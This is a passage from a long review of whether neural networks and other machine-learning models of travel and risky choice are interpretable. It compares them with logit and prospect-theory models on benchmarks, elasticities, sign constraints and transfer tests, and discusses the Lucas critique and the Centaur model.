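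Wang and colleagues also calculated the welfare benefit of making driving a dollar cheaper. They first averaged each person's utility of a dollar across the training runs, because individual networks gave unreasonable values. The resulting benefit was 520 dollars, close to the logit model's 491.

### Benchmarks of choice models against machine learning

The Singapore study tested one kind of network on one survey. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader comparison, with 6,970 experiments on 105 models. The experiments used American, British and Singaporean travel data, in samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 observations. Deep networks and ensembles, which combine many simpler models, had the highest hit rates, but choice models were only 3 to 4 percentage points behind the best. Choice models were also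 much slower to fit, and some became impractical with large samples.

The researchers also collected 35 earlier studies, in which a choice model never came first on its own and tied for first only once.

*Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and Zheng, 2024), the journal version of the benchmark, analyses the experiments as a tournament to separate each model's underlying predictive value from luck. Many machine-learning models still beat the choice models by a statistically clear margin. But the source of the data, the inputs and the kind of choice explained performance better than the type of model did, so a planner cannot assume that the best model in one city will be the best in another.

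Some of the machine-learning models' lead in earlier studies may come from how researchers split their data. Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) reviewed this literature and found five common mistakes likely to bias performance estimates. One problem is splitting travel diaries by trip. Suppose a woman drives to work and back, with her morning trip in the training set and her evening trip in the test set. A flexible model can in effect identify her from her age, income and address and repeat her morning choice. This raises its score without helping it predict other people's choices, and a small logit has less capacity to memorise people in this way. Hillel (2021), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*, kept related trips together and found that the flexible models had only a slight advantage, much smaller than earlier studies had suggested.

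This casts some doubt on the networks' lead in the studies above. In the Singapore study, Wang and colleagues split the answers almost exactly 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets (5,050, 1,684 and 1,684 answers), which suggests that they did not keep each person's answers together. They do not mention keeping households together in the household survey test either.

Muñoz and colleagues did split their data by person. They compared five logit-type models with a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One of the datasets holds 9,207 choices between train, car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed service in Switzerland. The results for people the models had not seen were:

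| | Log-likelihood | Average probability given to the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1,246 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | −1,234 | 0.59 |
| XGBoost | −1,156 | 0.61 |
| Random forest | −1,073 | 0.64 |

The neural network did only slightly better than the logit on log-likelihood and slightly worse on the other measure. On a test set of about 1,840 choices, its average log loss was about 0.007 lower than the logit's. By the identity for log loss, this is also the estimated difference in their divergence from the true probabilities. The random forest's average log loss was about 0.094 lower than the logit's.

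In a survey about Covid vaccines in the United Kingdom, the gains were small for every method. XGBoost had the best log-likelihood on new respondents, at −3,364, compared with −3,388 for the neural network and −3,468 for the logit. Respondents refused a vaccine in 6.8 per cent of choices. In those cases, each of the eight models assigned refusal an average probability of only about 9 or 10 per cent, so none predicted well who would refuse.

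The random forest's success on the Swiss data complicates the second definition of interpretability. Judged by held-out log-likelihood, it came closest to the true choice probabilities. But a standard decision tree gives everyone in the same branch the same prediction, so a forest's probability function is a series of flat steps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is any elasticity calculated from the slope. A planner can still estimate the effect of a large fare change by comparing predictions at the old and new fares, but the estimate depends on where the steps fall.

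These benchmarks also test models on data from the same surveys used for training, whereas planners often need forecasts for longer trips, higher fares or new services. *Combine and conquer* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2023) addresses this by comparing the fit and elasticities of very different models on trips unlike those used to estimate them. It proposes averaging across different kinds of model, which can cancel errors that repeated trainings of a single network would share, if those models make different mistakes.

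## Whether adding choice theory makes networks more realistic

Hess and van Cranenburgh's proposal to average different kinds of model leaves each model as it was. Wang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on theory-based residual networks, combine a choice theory with a neural network one step earlier, in the utilities. Wang and colleagues compute the utility of option k as

V_k = (1 − d) × V_k(theory) + d × V_k(network)

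and turn the results into probabilities with the usual softmax. The number d lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the network. Suppose the theory puts the car 0.43 ahead of the bus, as in the Bay Area example, while the network puts the bus 30 ahead of the car. With d = 0.008, the car's lead shrinks to 0.19, and the probability of taking the bus rises from 39 to 45 per cent.

The researchers train the model in two stages. They first fit the theory's coefficients to people's choices. They then freeze those coefficients and train the network so that the combined utilities fit the choices, with the network capturing what the theory missed. They preferred this to training both parts at once because the network might otherwise absorb patterns that the theory could have explained.

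The design is meant to balance the theory's approximation error against the network's estimation error. Wang and colleagues prove that

estimation error ≤ 2 × [(1 − d) × R(theory) + d × R(network)]

where R is the Rademacher complexity. A small d therefore reduces the contribution of the network, which is usually much the more complex part. They also read the best value of d as a diagnosis. If the mixture works best with a tiny d, the theory was nearly complete. If it works best with a large d, the theory misses much of how people choose.

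### Three theories and their data

The first version uses a logit model and the Singapore travel survey. The other two use experiments that the economists Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen ran in Vietnam and published in 2010.

In one experiment, people chose between pairs of lotteries (5,249 choices). The theory here is prospect theory, which values a lottery by adding up c(x) × w(p) over its possible payoffs x and their probabilities p:

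c(x) = x^a for gains and −λ(−x)^a for losses

w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^γ)

When λ is above 1, people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. When γ is 0.7, they give unlikely outcomes too much weight, treating a 1 per cent chance as about 5 per cent, while they treat a 50 per cent chance as about 46 per cent.

In the other experiment, people made 5,340 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward x that arrives after t days has utility βx × exp(−rt), where β captures a preference for the present. With β = 0.8 and r = 0.01, a payment of 100 in thirty days is worth about 59 today. In both theories, the parameters depend on personal characteristics such as age and schooling.

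Wang and colleagues combined each theory with a network of three layers and then with one of five, each layer having 100 units. With three layers, the test results included these:

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel in Singapore | Logit | 50.6% | 1.254 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.00001 | 53.1% | 1.207 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.008 | 57.0% | 1.237 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.05 | 56.1% | 1.572 |
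| | Network | 55.8% | 2.861 |
| Lotteries | Prospect theory | 69.2% | 0.602 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.9 | 89.2% | 0.343 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.99 | 88.6% | 0.318 |
| | Network | 88.3% | 0.353 |
| Delayed rewards | Hyperbolic discounting | 56.7% | 0.684 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.437 |
| | Mixture, d = 0.99 | 76.0% | 0.444 |
| | Network | 71.2% | 0.909 |

The best mixture is more accurate than both of its parts in all three cases, but it beats the plain network by only about 20 choices in the Singapore test set and about nine of 1,050 in the lottery test set. Wang and colleagues also compared 26 values of d on the test set itself, which biases the best value's measured accuracy upward. They advise users of the method to choose d on separate validation data.

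The gains over the two psychological theories are much larger. Some of this may come from recognising individual participants, since the paper does not mention keeping each participant's answers together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

### Log loss and the true probabilities

Held-out log loss, in the last column of the table, bears more directly on the second definition of interpretability than accuracy does, because the difference between two models' log losses estimates the difference in their divergence from the true probabilities. In Singapore, ranking the logit and the network by log loss instead of accuracy reverses their order. The network's log loss is 2.861, which is worse than the 1.609 (log 5) scored by a model that ignores fares, times and people and gives each of the five options a 20 per cent chance.

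A model can be right 55.8 per cent of the time and still score this badly if it is far too confident. For the average to reach 2.861, the network must typically have assigned a probability of about 1 per cent or less to the option people chose when its top prediction was wrong.

The formal definition uses squared distance, which penalises overconfidence less, but the paper reports no Brier scores. The network probably does badly on that measure too. A model that always put 100 per cent on one option and was right 55.8 per cent of the time would have a Brier score of 0.88, summed over the five options, which is worse than the 0.80 for giving each option 20 per cent.

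Judging by log loss, the plain network was further from the truth than the logit. This supports the low rating Wang and colleagues gave networks in 2020, but only for networks trained this way, with settings fixed in advance and little tuning. They did this to isolate the effect of d. When Feng and colleagues chose a network's settings on validation data, it had a better log-likelihood than the logit on 10,000 trips in both Chicago and London. So part of the mixture's advantage in Singapore comes from comparing it with a badly overfitted network.

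The preferred mixture, with d = 0.008, is also not the closest to the truth. Its log loss is only 0.017 below the logit's, which could easily be chance, and the mixture with d = 0.00001 does better. With the five-layer network, all three mixtures in the results table are worse than the logit, with log losses of 1.348, 3.118 and 3.342. The mixture with a log loss of 3.342 has the highest accuracy of any model in the Singapore comparison, 57.8 per cent.

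Training the logit and the three-layer network together at d = 0.008 gave the lowest log loss in Singapore, 1.150. Wang and colleagues considered this procedure less intuitive, but a modeller who cared only about closeness to the true probabilities would choose it.

The mixtures have more support in the Vietnamese data, where they beat the theory on log loss with both networks. In the lottery data, most of the improvement comes from the network, which does nearly as well alone. Adding the theory matters more for delayed rewards, where it halves the network's log loss.

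### What the weight d measures

The d that gave the highest accuracy was 0.008 for the logit, 0.05 for hyperbolic discounting and 0.9 for prospect theory. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first two theories are relatively complete and that prospect theory has more room for improvement. They point out that the best d rises with the gap in accuracy between theory and network, which was 5.2 points for the logit, 14.5 for discounting and 19.1 for prospect theory.

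The discounting result makes this reading hard to accept, because the discounting model had a small d even though it predicted these choices barely better than a coin flip. Its log loss was 0.684, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a coin flip.

The formula suggests that this happens because a network can undo a small d by making the weights in its last layer larger. For example, 0.00001 times a utility of 50,000 equals 0.5 times a utility of 1. To overturn the car's lead of 0.43 in the Bay Area example, a network with d = 0.00001 would have to put the bus about 43,000 ahead. Something like this must have happened for some people in Singapore, because a mixture with that d was 2.5 points more accurate than the logit.

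The theory's weight is just as hard to interpret in the logit version. The first stage of training fits (1 − d) times the logit's utility to the choices, so the coefficients grow to cancel the factor 1 − d.

When d is between 0 and 1, it affects how large the network's contribution is at the start and how quickly it grows over 5,000 training steps, but not which functions this mixture can represent. This can still prevent overfitting, much as stopping early does, but the best d then depends on the training procedure. The bound on estimation error helps only if the network's weights stay small.

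The best d also depends on the measure and the network. In Singapore it is 0.008 by accuracy with three layers, and among the mixtures in the results table it is 0.00001 by log loss and 0.05 by accuracy with five layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best d is more likely a range than a single number. A range this wide is little evidence of how complete a theory is.

### Fares, elasticities and small disturbances

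Wang and colleagues base their claim about interpretability mainly on the shape of the utility functions. In the plain Singapore network, the utility of the bus at first rises with its fare. In the mixture with d = 0.008, the utility generally falls as the fare or travel time increases, though less evenly than in the logit, where it falls in a straight line. They describe the mixture's pattern as richer and as reflecting how people really decide.

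The elasticities show a similar compromise. A one per cent rise in the cost of the bus changes the probability of each option by these percentages:

| | Logit | Network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | −0.577 | −1.842 | −0.936 |
| Walking | 0.149 | −0.563 | −0.262 |
| Ridesharing | 0.149 | −0.193 | −0.017 |
| Driving | 0.149 | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 0.149 | 1.505 | 0.346 |

The mixture drops the logit's assumption that every other option gains equally, and its figures are less extreme than the network's. But it still implies that people walk less when the bus becomes more expensive. Adding choice theory reduced the size of such errors more than their number. Across all the costs and times in the study, 9 of the network's 36 effects on competing options are negative, compared with 7 of the mixture's.

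The differences matter to an operator. If elasticities are constant, a 10 per cent fare rise would increase bus revenue by 4 per cent under the logit, increase it by less than 1 per cent under the mixture, and reduce it by 8 per cent under the network. The survey contains no real fare change that could show which prediction is right.

Wang and colleagues also tested how easily small disturbances upset each model. One of their tests moves every input slightly in the direction that hurts the prediction most:

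x_new = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

In Singapore, the logit became more accurate than the network once ε exceeded 0.03 standard deviations. For the bus, this means changing the fare by about 4 Singapore cents and the in-vehicle time by about half a minute, with equally small changes to all the other inputs. The mixture was more robust than the network. Random disturbances of the same kind hardly affected any of the models, so the weakness concerns unlucky combinations of inputs rather than ordinary errors in the data.

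In the lottery data, prospect theory itself was the most fragile, because its predictions change sharply when probabilities are near zero. Adding a theory therefore makes a network less fragile only if the theory itself is not fragile.

### Other ways to build theory into a network

In another 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues built the theory into the network's connections instead of combining a fixed theory with a free network. They computed the utility of each option only from its own attributes and the traveller's characteristics, so the cost of parking could not affect the utility of taking the bus. For a network with ten layers of about 600 units, this cuts the number of weights from three million to half a million. Accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with a fully connected network, both in the Singapore survey and in a public dataset on train travel.

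They take this as evidence that people judge each option by its own attributes. The evidence is weak because even a false restriction can improve predictions by reducing estimation error. This restriction also brings back the logit's fixed ratio of drivers to walkers among passengers who give up the bus.

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, let a network choose the coefficients of a logit instead. Their model, TasteNet, takes a person's characteristics z and returns that person's sensitivity to time or cost:

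V_k = β(z) × x_k

A final transformation such as −exp(·) keeps a coefficient negative for everyone. Each person's response to time is still a straight line, but its slope can vary between people in complicated ways.

Han and colleagues tested TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices for which they knew the true elasticities and values of time. Its values of time were off by 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for two logits that left out some of the interactions between characteristics. Its elasticities were off by 2 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the logits. This tests economic quantities directly, which the interpretation loss does not. However, the simulated people responded linearly to time and cost, as TasteNet assumes. In the Chicago survey of 10,000 trips that Feng and colleagues used, TasteNet with this kind of constraint had a log-likelihood of −1,440, slightly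 worse than a logit's −1,426 and much worse than an ordinary network's −1,352.

Researchers disagree about how much of choice theory networks should keep. *ResLogit* (Wong and Farooq, 2019) adds layers to a logit so that one option's attributes can change another's utility. The model need not be consistent with utility maximisation. Wong and Farooq accept this because people's choices show anchoring, regret and the influence of decoys, which are unattractive extra options that make similar ones look better.

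*Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* takes the opposite approach. Its networks, called RUMnets, can approximate any model in which people maximise a random utility, and every RUMnet is itself such a model. Adding an option can therefore never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. This rules out decoy effects, which helps only if the people being modelled do not show them. RUMnets were competitive with other choice models and machine-learning methods on two real datasets, so the restriction does not necessarily reduce accuracy much.

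### Accepted knowledge as a substitute for the truth

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, so Wang and colleagues instead use the other part of their definition, consistency with accepted knowledge. They judge a model favourably if utility falls with cost and rises with the size of a reward.

There is a good argument that adding choice theory makes networks more realistic. In *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021) distinguish predicting choices in familiar conditions from predicting them at prices outside the data, or after somebody intervenes to change a price. A fitted curve is arbitrary beyond the data unless the modeller assumes something about its overall shape. More data of the same kind may not help at all in predicting the effect of an intervention.

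The economist Susan Athey gives an example that works like the earlier one about fares and scarce parking. Hotels raise prices when they expect to be full, so a model that fits the data perfectly would predict that a tax on rooms attracts guests. Someone who rejects this model because its slope has the wrong sign will be further from the true probability function but closer to the tax's actual effect. Accepted knowledge can therefore supply information that the interpretation loss leaves out.

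However, a sign constraint alone would not fix the hotel model. If the data favour a positive price coefficient and the constraint forbids one, the best-fitting value is close to zero. The model would then satisfy the constraint but imply that prices hardly matter.

Feng and colleagues provide evidence that accepted knowledge can also bring a network closer to the true probabilities. They trained networks to minimise

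L + λ Σ R(x_i)

where L is the log loss and R adds up the slopes that have the wrong sign, such as a probability of driving that rises with the cost of driving. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are the results with a penalty on the slopes of utility, where the last column gives the share of people who respond to a higher cost in the expected direction:

| Test | Log-likelihood without → with penalty | Expected direction |
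|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | −1,352 → −1,350 | 89% → 98% |
| London, 10,000 trips | −1,292 → −1,289 | 95% → 99% |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | −375 → −374 | 66% → 99% |
| London, 1,000 trips | −323 → −318 | 90% → 99% |
| Chicago, costliest trips | −1,356 → −1,168 | 32% → 92% |
| London, costliest trips | −1,138 → −1,108 | 19% → 98% |

The penalty was designed to improve the measure in the last column. The log-likelihood is a more independent check because it comes from held-out choices. It improved in every row, but the improvement was clear only when the test trips cost more than those in the training data. Theory should help most in that situation, and planners often need forecasts for it. However, with 1,000 Chicago trips, accuracy fell from 70.5 to 67.6 per cent when the penalty was added.

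The improvement came from the knowledge that higher costs put people off, not simply from flatter curves. When Feng and colleagues penalised all steep slopes, whatever their sign, the share of people in the larger Chicago sample who responded in the expected direction fell from 89 to as little as 71 per cent. *DIM* (2025), a more recent method, also adds a penalty without changing the network's architecture. It measures how far predictions depart from the expected direction by comparing them with a straight line.

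With 10,000 trips, a strong enough penalty started to worsen the fit. Feng and colleagues suggest that some people may really behave irregularly, for instance over certain price ranges. They also suggest that a conflict between the penalty and the data can reveal a mistaken assumption. A hard constraint would not reveal the mistake. Their measure averages over people because economists have better grounds for expecting total demand to fall as price rises than for expecting each person's demand to do so.

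### Passing a test by construction

Judging a model by accepted knowledge is risky because the modeller may have built that knowledge into it. If a mixture contains a logit with a negative fare coefficient, a falling demand curve partly reflects that logit and is not new evidence about commuters. Han and colleagues explicitly use this standard. They call a model interpretable if it gives credible answers to what-if questions about particular people, where "credible" means consistent with prior knowledge, and they add that prior knowledge can change.

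Two papers from 2026 show that a guarantee of this kind can fall well short of evidence. Both study tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables of data so that they can make predictions for a new table with little setup. In *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, Yingshuo Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, Mitra, predicted London travel choices with 74.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.8 per cent for a logit. But raising the cost of an option lowered its predicted probability in only 50.8 per cent of cases, and the implied value of time was negative for 65 per cent of the driving observations.

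Their remedy resembles the residual network. They fit a logit with negative cost and time coefficients, freeze it, and add a correction that depends on the foundation model's predicted probabilities q:

V_k = V_k(logit) + g_k(q)

The resulting model, called an adapter, responded to costs in the right direction in 100 per cent of cases. But the adapter could not fail this test, because q was kept at its old value when a cost was raised, so only the logit could respond.

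The team's follow-up paper, *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026), states that the correction has no slope when q is fixed, so the value of time is exactly the logit's ratio of coefficients. If the logit is wrong, the correction cannot fix that ratio. The foundation model improves predictions of observed choices but adds no knowledge about how people trade time against money.

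The follow-up also explains why training in two stages matters. Suppose the correction can recover the fare from q. Then a logit term of −0.10 × fare fits the choices exactly as well as −0.02 × fare in the logit plus −0.08 × fare in the correction, but the second version makes the value of time five times as large. When Yingshuo Wang and colleagues trained both parts together on the two transport datasets, the logit's cost coefficient shrank to between about a quarter and a third of its size. The same problem could affect the jointly trained residual network, despite its better log loss.

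They then let the foundation model respond to price changes as well. In 8 of 10 repetitions, the combined model now predicted more driving in London after a 10 per cent rise in the cost of driving. In the Swissmetro survey, the predicted response stayed in the right direction, but the typical observation's value of time moved 10 to 38 per cent away from the logit's. A modeller can keep the guarantee or use the foundation model's response to price changes, but not both, and neither option includes a check against what travellers would do.

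The accuracy gains also depend on how the data are split. With Mitra, the adapter beat the logit on Swissmetro by 12.6 percentage points when the researchers split the answers at random, but by only 5.7 points when no respondent appeared in both training and test data. The residual networks' gains might also shrink if respondents were kept separate.

The clearest reason for caution is that the two papers' values of time for London differ widely. In the first paper, which used 10,000 trips, the logit's value for an hour on public transport was 1.76 pounds. In the second, which used the full survey of about 81,000 trips, it was 19.80 pounds. The adapters inherited these values, so one would make a faster bus service look about eleven times as valuable as the other, yet both scored 100 per cent for responding to costs in the right direction.

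## Whether matching people's choices reveals how they decide

Suppose a planner had the true choice probability function s*(x) for a city's commuters, so that the interpretation loss was zero. The planner would know that 40 per cent of commuters in certain circumstances take the bus, but not whether those commuters compare costs and times every morning, follow a habit or barely think about it. Wang and colleagues want models to come close to the true behavioural mechanism, but their measure compares only probabilities, and very different decision processes can produce the same probabilities.

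### Three processes that produce a logit

The logit formula is the best-known example. McFadden derived it from utility maximisation, with an independent Gumbel term in each option's utility.

The psychologist Duncan Luce had reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming that people maximise anything. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. If a commuter is twice as likely to take the bus as to walk, that stays true when a car becomes available. If walking has a weight of 1 and every other option k has a weight w_k equal to its probability divided by that of walking, then the probability of option k is w_k divided by the sum of all the weights. Writing V_k for log w_k turns this into the softmax. Someone who chose by drawing lots with these probabilities would satisfy the axiom.

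In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the formula from the cost of paying attention. Their commuter does not know this morning's payoffs v, which depend on traffic and delays, and finding out takes effort. Let P_k(v) be the probability of choosing option k when the payoffs are v, and let A_k be the average of that probability over all mornings. The commuter chooses the probabilities to maximise

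E[Σ P_k(v) × v_k] − λ × E[Σ P_k(v) × log(P_k(v) / A_k)]

The first term is the average payoff. The second is a penalty for attention, where λ is the penalty per unit of information. This penalty is zero for someone who chooses the same way every morning, and it rises as choices follow the morning's conditions more closely.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot bring any gain. This means that

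v_k − λ × log(P_k(v) / A_k)

has the same value for every option the commuter ever uses. Solving for P_k(v), and requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives

P_k(v) = A_k exp(v_k/λ) / Σ A_j exp(v_j/λ)

This is a logit in which the utility of option k is v_k/λ + log A_k. If the options look equally good in advance, the A terms cancel and leave the ordinary logit formula.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the bus is better than the car by 0.4 on half the mornings and worse by 0.4 on the other half. The commuter takes the bus 60 per cent of the time on the good mornings and 40 per cent on the bad ones. A utility maximiser with Gumbel terms and the same payoffs would choose the bus with the same probabilities.

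Now the city puts live travel times on everyone's phone, which halves the effort of learning them. The inattentive commuter's probabilities move to 69 and 31 per cent. If the randomness came from tastes the survey missed, such as a liking for reading on the bus, the probabilities would stay at 60 and 40 per cent. The planner's fitted curve is equally consistent with both forecasts.

### Policies that change the process

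A reform can also make a perfect choice probability function out of date, as the example of the inattentive commuter shows. If λ stays at 1 but the city improves the bus so that it is better on 55 per cent of mornings instead of 50, the commuter leans towards the bus before checking, and the average probability of taking it rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Even on mornings when the car is better by 0.4, the probability of taking the bus rises from 40 to 67 per cent, because the commuter's expectations have changed, although nothing else about those mornings has.

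The economist Robert Lucas raised this kind of objection against the forecasting models of his profession in 1976. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy. A standard illustration is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

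unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. While people expect 2 per cent inflation, a year with 4 per cent brings unemployment down to 4 per cent. An analyst who plotted past years would conclude that the government can buy jobs with inflation. If the government then keeps inflation at 4 per cent, people come to expect it and unemployment returns to 5.

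Bus fares can work the same way. Suppose a dollar on today's fare lowers the relative utility of the bus by 0.1, and a dollar on the expected future fare lowers it by 0.3, because expected fares determine whether a household buys a second car. Past fare cuts were mostly short promotions, so a dollar off today's fare lowered the expected fare by only 20 cents. A model fitted to data from those cuts therefore estimates an effect of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.16. For a commuter with a 40 per cent probability of taking the bus, it predicts 44 per cent after a one-dollar cut. If the cut is permanent, the expected fare also falls by a dollar, so the effect is 0.4 and the true probability is 50 per cent.

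A fitted function can also mislead when a company sets prices in response to demand, even if nobody's decision process changes, as with the hotels that charge more when they expect to be full. Recording expected demand would help there, provided that prices also vary for other reasons. Better records of past promotions, however, would not reveal the effect of a permanent fare cut unless some past cuts were also permanent or the modeller knew how people form expectations.

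### Friedman's case for judging models by their predictions

Milton Friedman took a more relaxed view in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", arguing that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection in themselves. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player solves the equations of motion will predict his shots well, even if he knows no mathematics. On this view, a planner can use a logit model without asking whether commuters maximise utility, draw lots or ration their attention.

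Friedman's view and the Lucas critique can be reconciled, because Lucas was also objecting to bad predictions. By Friedman's standard, a model meant to forecast the effect of a new fare policy has to predict behaviour under that policy, so predicting more data from the old policy well is not enough. For example, McFadden's forecast for the BART railway was accurate because two errors cancelled out, which might not happen on a line with different walking distances.

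A practical compromise is to test models on conditions unlike those in the training data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, uses the term "portability" for success on such tests. One way to measure it is to train a model on data from one randomly chosen setting, test it on another, and repeat this for many pairs. Liang describes such a comparison for models of how people value risky prospects. Flexible machine-learning models predicted better within each setting, but economic models transferred better between settings. This advantage appeared when the two settings involved different lotteries. In another comparison, economic models gave better recommendations than black-box methods for cash-transfer programmes in new places.

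This is some evidence that economic models capture structure that persists, though Liang cautions that nobody yet knows how widely the result applies. An economic model can also fit well because it is flexible enough to fit many different patterns of behaviour. Researchers have measured how restrictive models are by fitting them to randomly generated patterns. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and 1 means it does no better than a simple baseline. A popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes. Its good fit to people's valuations of such lotteries is therefore weak evidence that people weigh payoffs and probabilities as the theory describes.

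### Theories of risky choice learned from data

Choices between gambles offer a better test than travel surveys, because researchers can invent thousands of problems and know everything participants were told. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The researchers used neural networks to search whole families of theories.

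Their simplest networks valued a gamble with the same kind of sum as prospect theory, adding up u(x) × π(p) over its payoffs and their probabilities. In expected utility theory, π(p) is just p, and the network has to find only the best shape for u. In prospect theory, it has to find both. Peterson and colleagues then removed restrictions one at a time. One family let payoffs and probabilities combine in any way within a gamble, and the most general family also let the value of one gamble depend on the other. They tested each family on about 1,000 problems that it had not seen and counted how often it favoured the same gamble as most participants:

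| Family | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and π | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

The gaps look small but were clearer in the mean squared error of the predicted choice proportions, the researchers' main measure. The largest improvement came from letting one gamble affect the value of the other. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory on these data. The learned curves for u looked much like those economists had proposed, with each extra dollar worth less than the one before.

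This design reveals more about the decision process than comparing one logit with one network. If the best possible theory in which people value each gamble separately predicts worse than one without that restriction, the data count against every theory of that type. Choice data can therefore rule out some processes, but they cannot identify a single one. Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model that switches between classic theories and matched the majority choice on 84.15 per cent of problems. They called it descriptive, did not claim to have found the decision process, and wrote that turning it into a process model would take human ingenuity.

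Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, outperformed the original on samples the size of earlier experiments, but the original did better on the full dataset. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple partly because their datasets were small.

### Transfer from online workers to the laboratory

The full online dataset, choices13k, came from 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker faced 20 problems for 75 cents and a bonus. In an older dataset, 446 participants recruited at two Israeli universities made choices on 150 problems of the same format. If a network trained on the online choices had learned how people in general decide between gambles, it should also predict these laboratory choices.

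In a 2024 test of transfer between laboratory and online datasets, every model, simple or complex, did much better on new problems from the dataset it was trained on than on problems from the other. A network tuned on the laboratory choices had a mean squared error of 0.0053 on held-out laboratory problems, a typical error of about 7 percentage points in the share of people choosing a gamble. On held-out online problems, its error was 0.0277, or about 17 points. Among models trained on the online data, a random forest predicted the laboratory choices better than the networks did.

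Much of the difference was in problems where one option was obviously better. One gamble dominates another if its chance of winning at least a given amount is never lower, whatever the amount, and is higher for some amounts. In the laboratory data, people chose the dominant gamble between 84 and 100 per cent of the time in 95 per cent of such problems. In the online data, that range was 62 to 97 per cent.

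The researchers suspected that online workers were simply choosing more carelessly. They took the laboratory network's probability p and adjusted it in two ways. A fraction of participants guessed at random, and the rest made noisier choices:

P = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × q, where log[q / (1 − q)] = 0.624 × log[p / (1 − p)]

For example, if 95 per cent of students choose the better gamble, the formula predicts that 76 per cent of online workers will. These two adjustments closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and networks trained on the online choices. They also worsened predictions for the laboratory data, as one would expect if the students were paying more attention than the online workers.

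The true choice probability function for the online workers includes their guesses. A network that reproduces it perfectly has an interpretation loss of zero, even though, according to this analysis, more than a quarter of the workers were not weighing the gambles. The same problem could arise in a travel survey about hypothetical trips. If 28 per cent of respondents clicked at random, every slope of s*(x) would be 28 per cent too flat, and a planner would underestimate how strongly commuters respond to fares.

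Carelessness can't explain the whole gap, since almost half of it remained. The two groups also differed in nationality, pay and how often they repeated each problem. Other studies have found that laboratory participants ignore instructions too. The result shows that a model can fit people's choices on nearly 10,000 problems well and still depend on who made them.

People may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, asked 58 participants to choose between a safe and a risky option based on descriptions of both, and repeated some of the problems one or two weeks later. The shares choosing the risky option in the two sessions had a correlation of about 0.85. Some published models' predictions correlate more strongly than that with people's choices. When Sifar and Srivastava fitted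 the model that won an earlier prediction tournament to one session and tested it on the other, its squared error more than doubled.

They conclude that very precise models capture accidents of one session. That may be too strong, because only about 29 people repeated each problem, and shares based on so few people vary by chance. Larger groups would probably be more consistent. But their experiment shows that a close fit to a single session overstates how much a model has learned about lasting preferences.

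### Centaur's results

Researchers have also disputed what prediction reveals in a much larger study. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on psychological experiments. The 160 experiments, which they rewrote as text, included choices13k and covered about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. Centaur takes the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response. The training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

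Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They report the log loss per response, for which lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
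| Logical reasoning, a new field | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, a log loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the response a participant gave, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur predicted better than these models in all but one of the experiments compared. In the second row, the new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the third, participants chose among three options instead of two.

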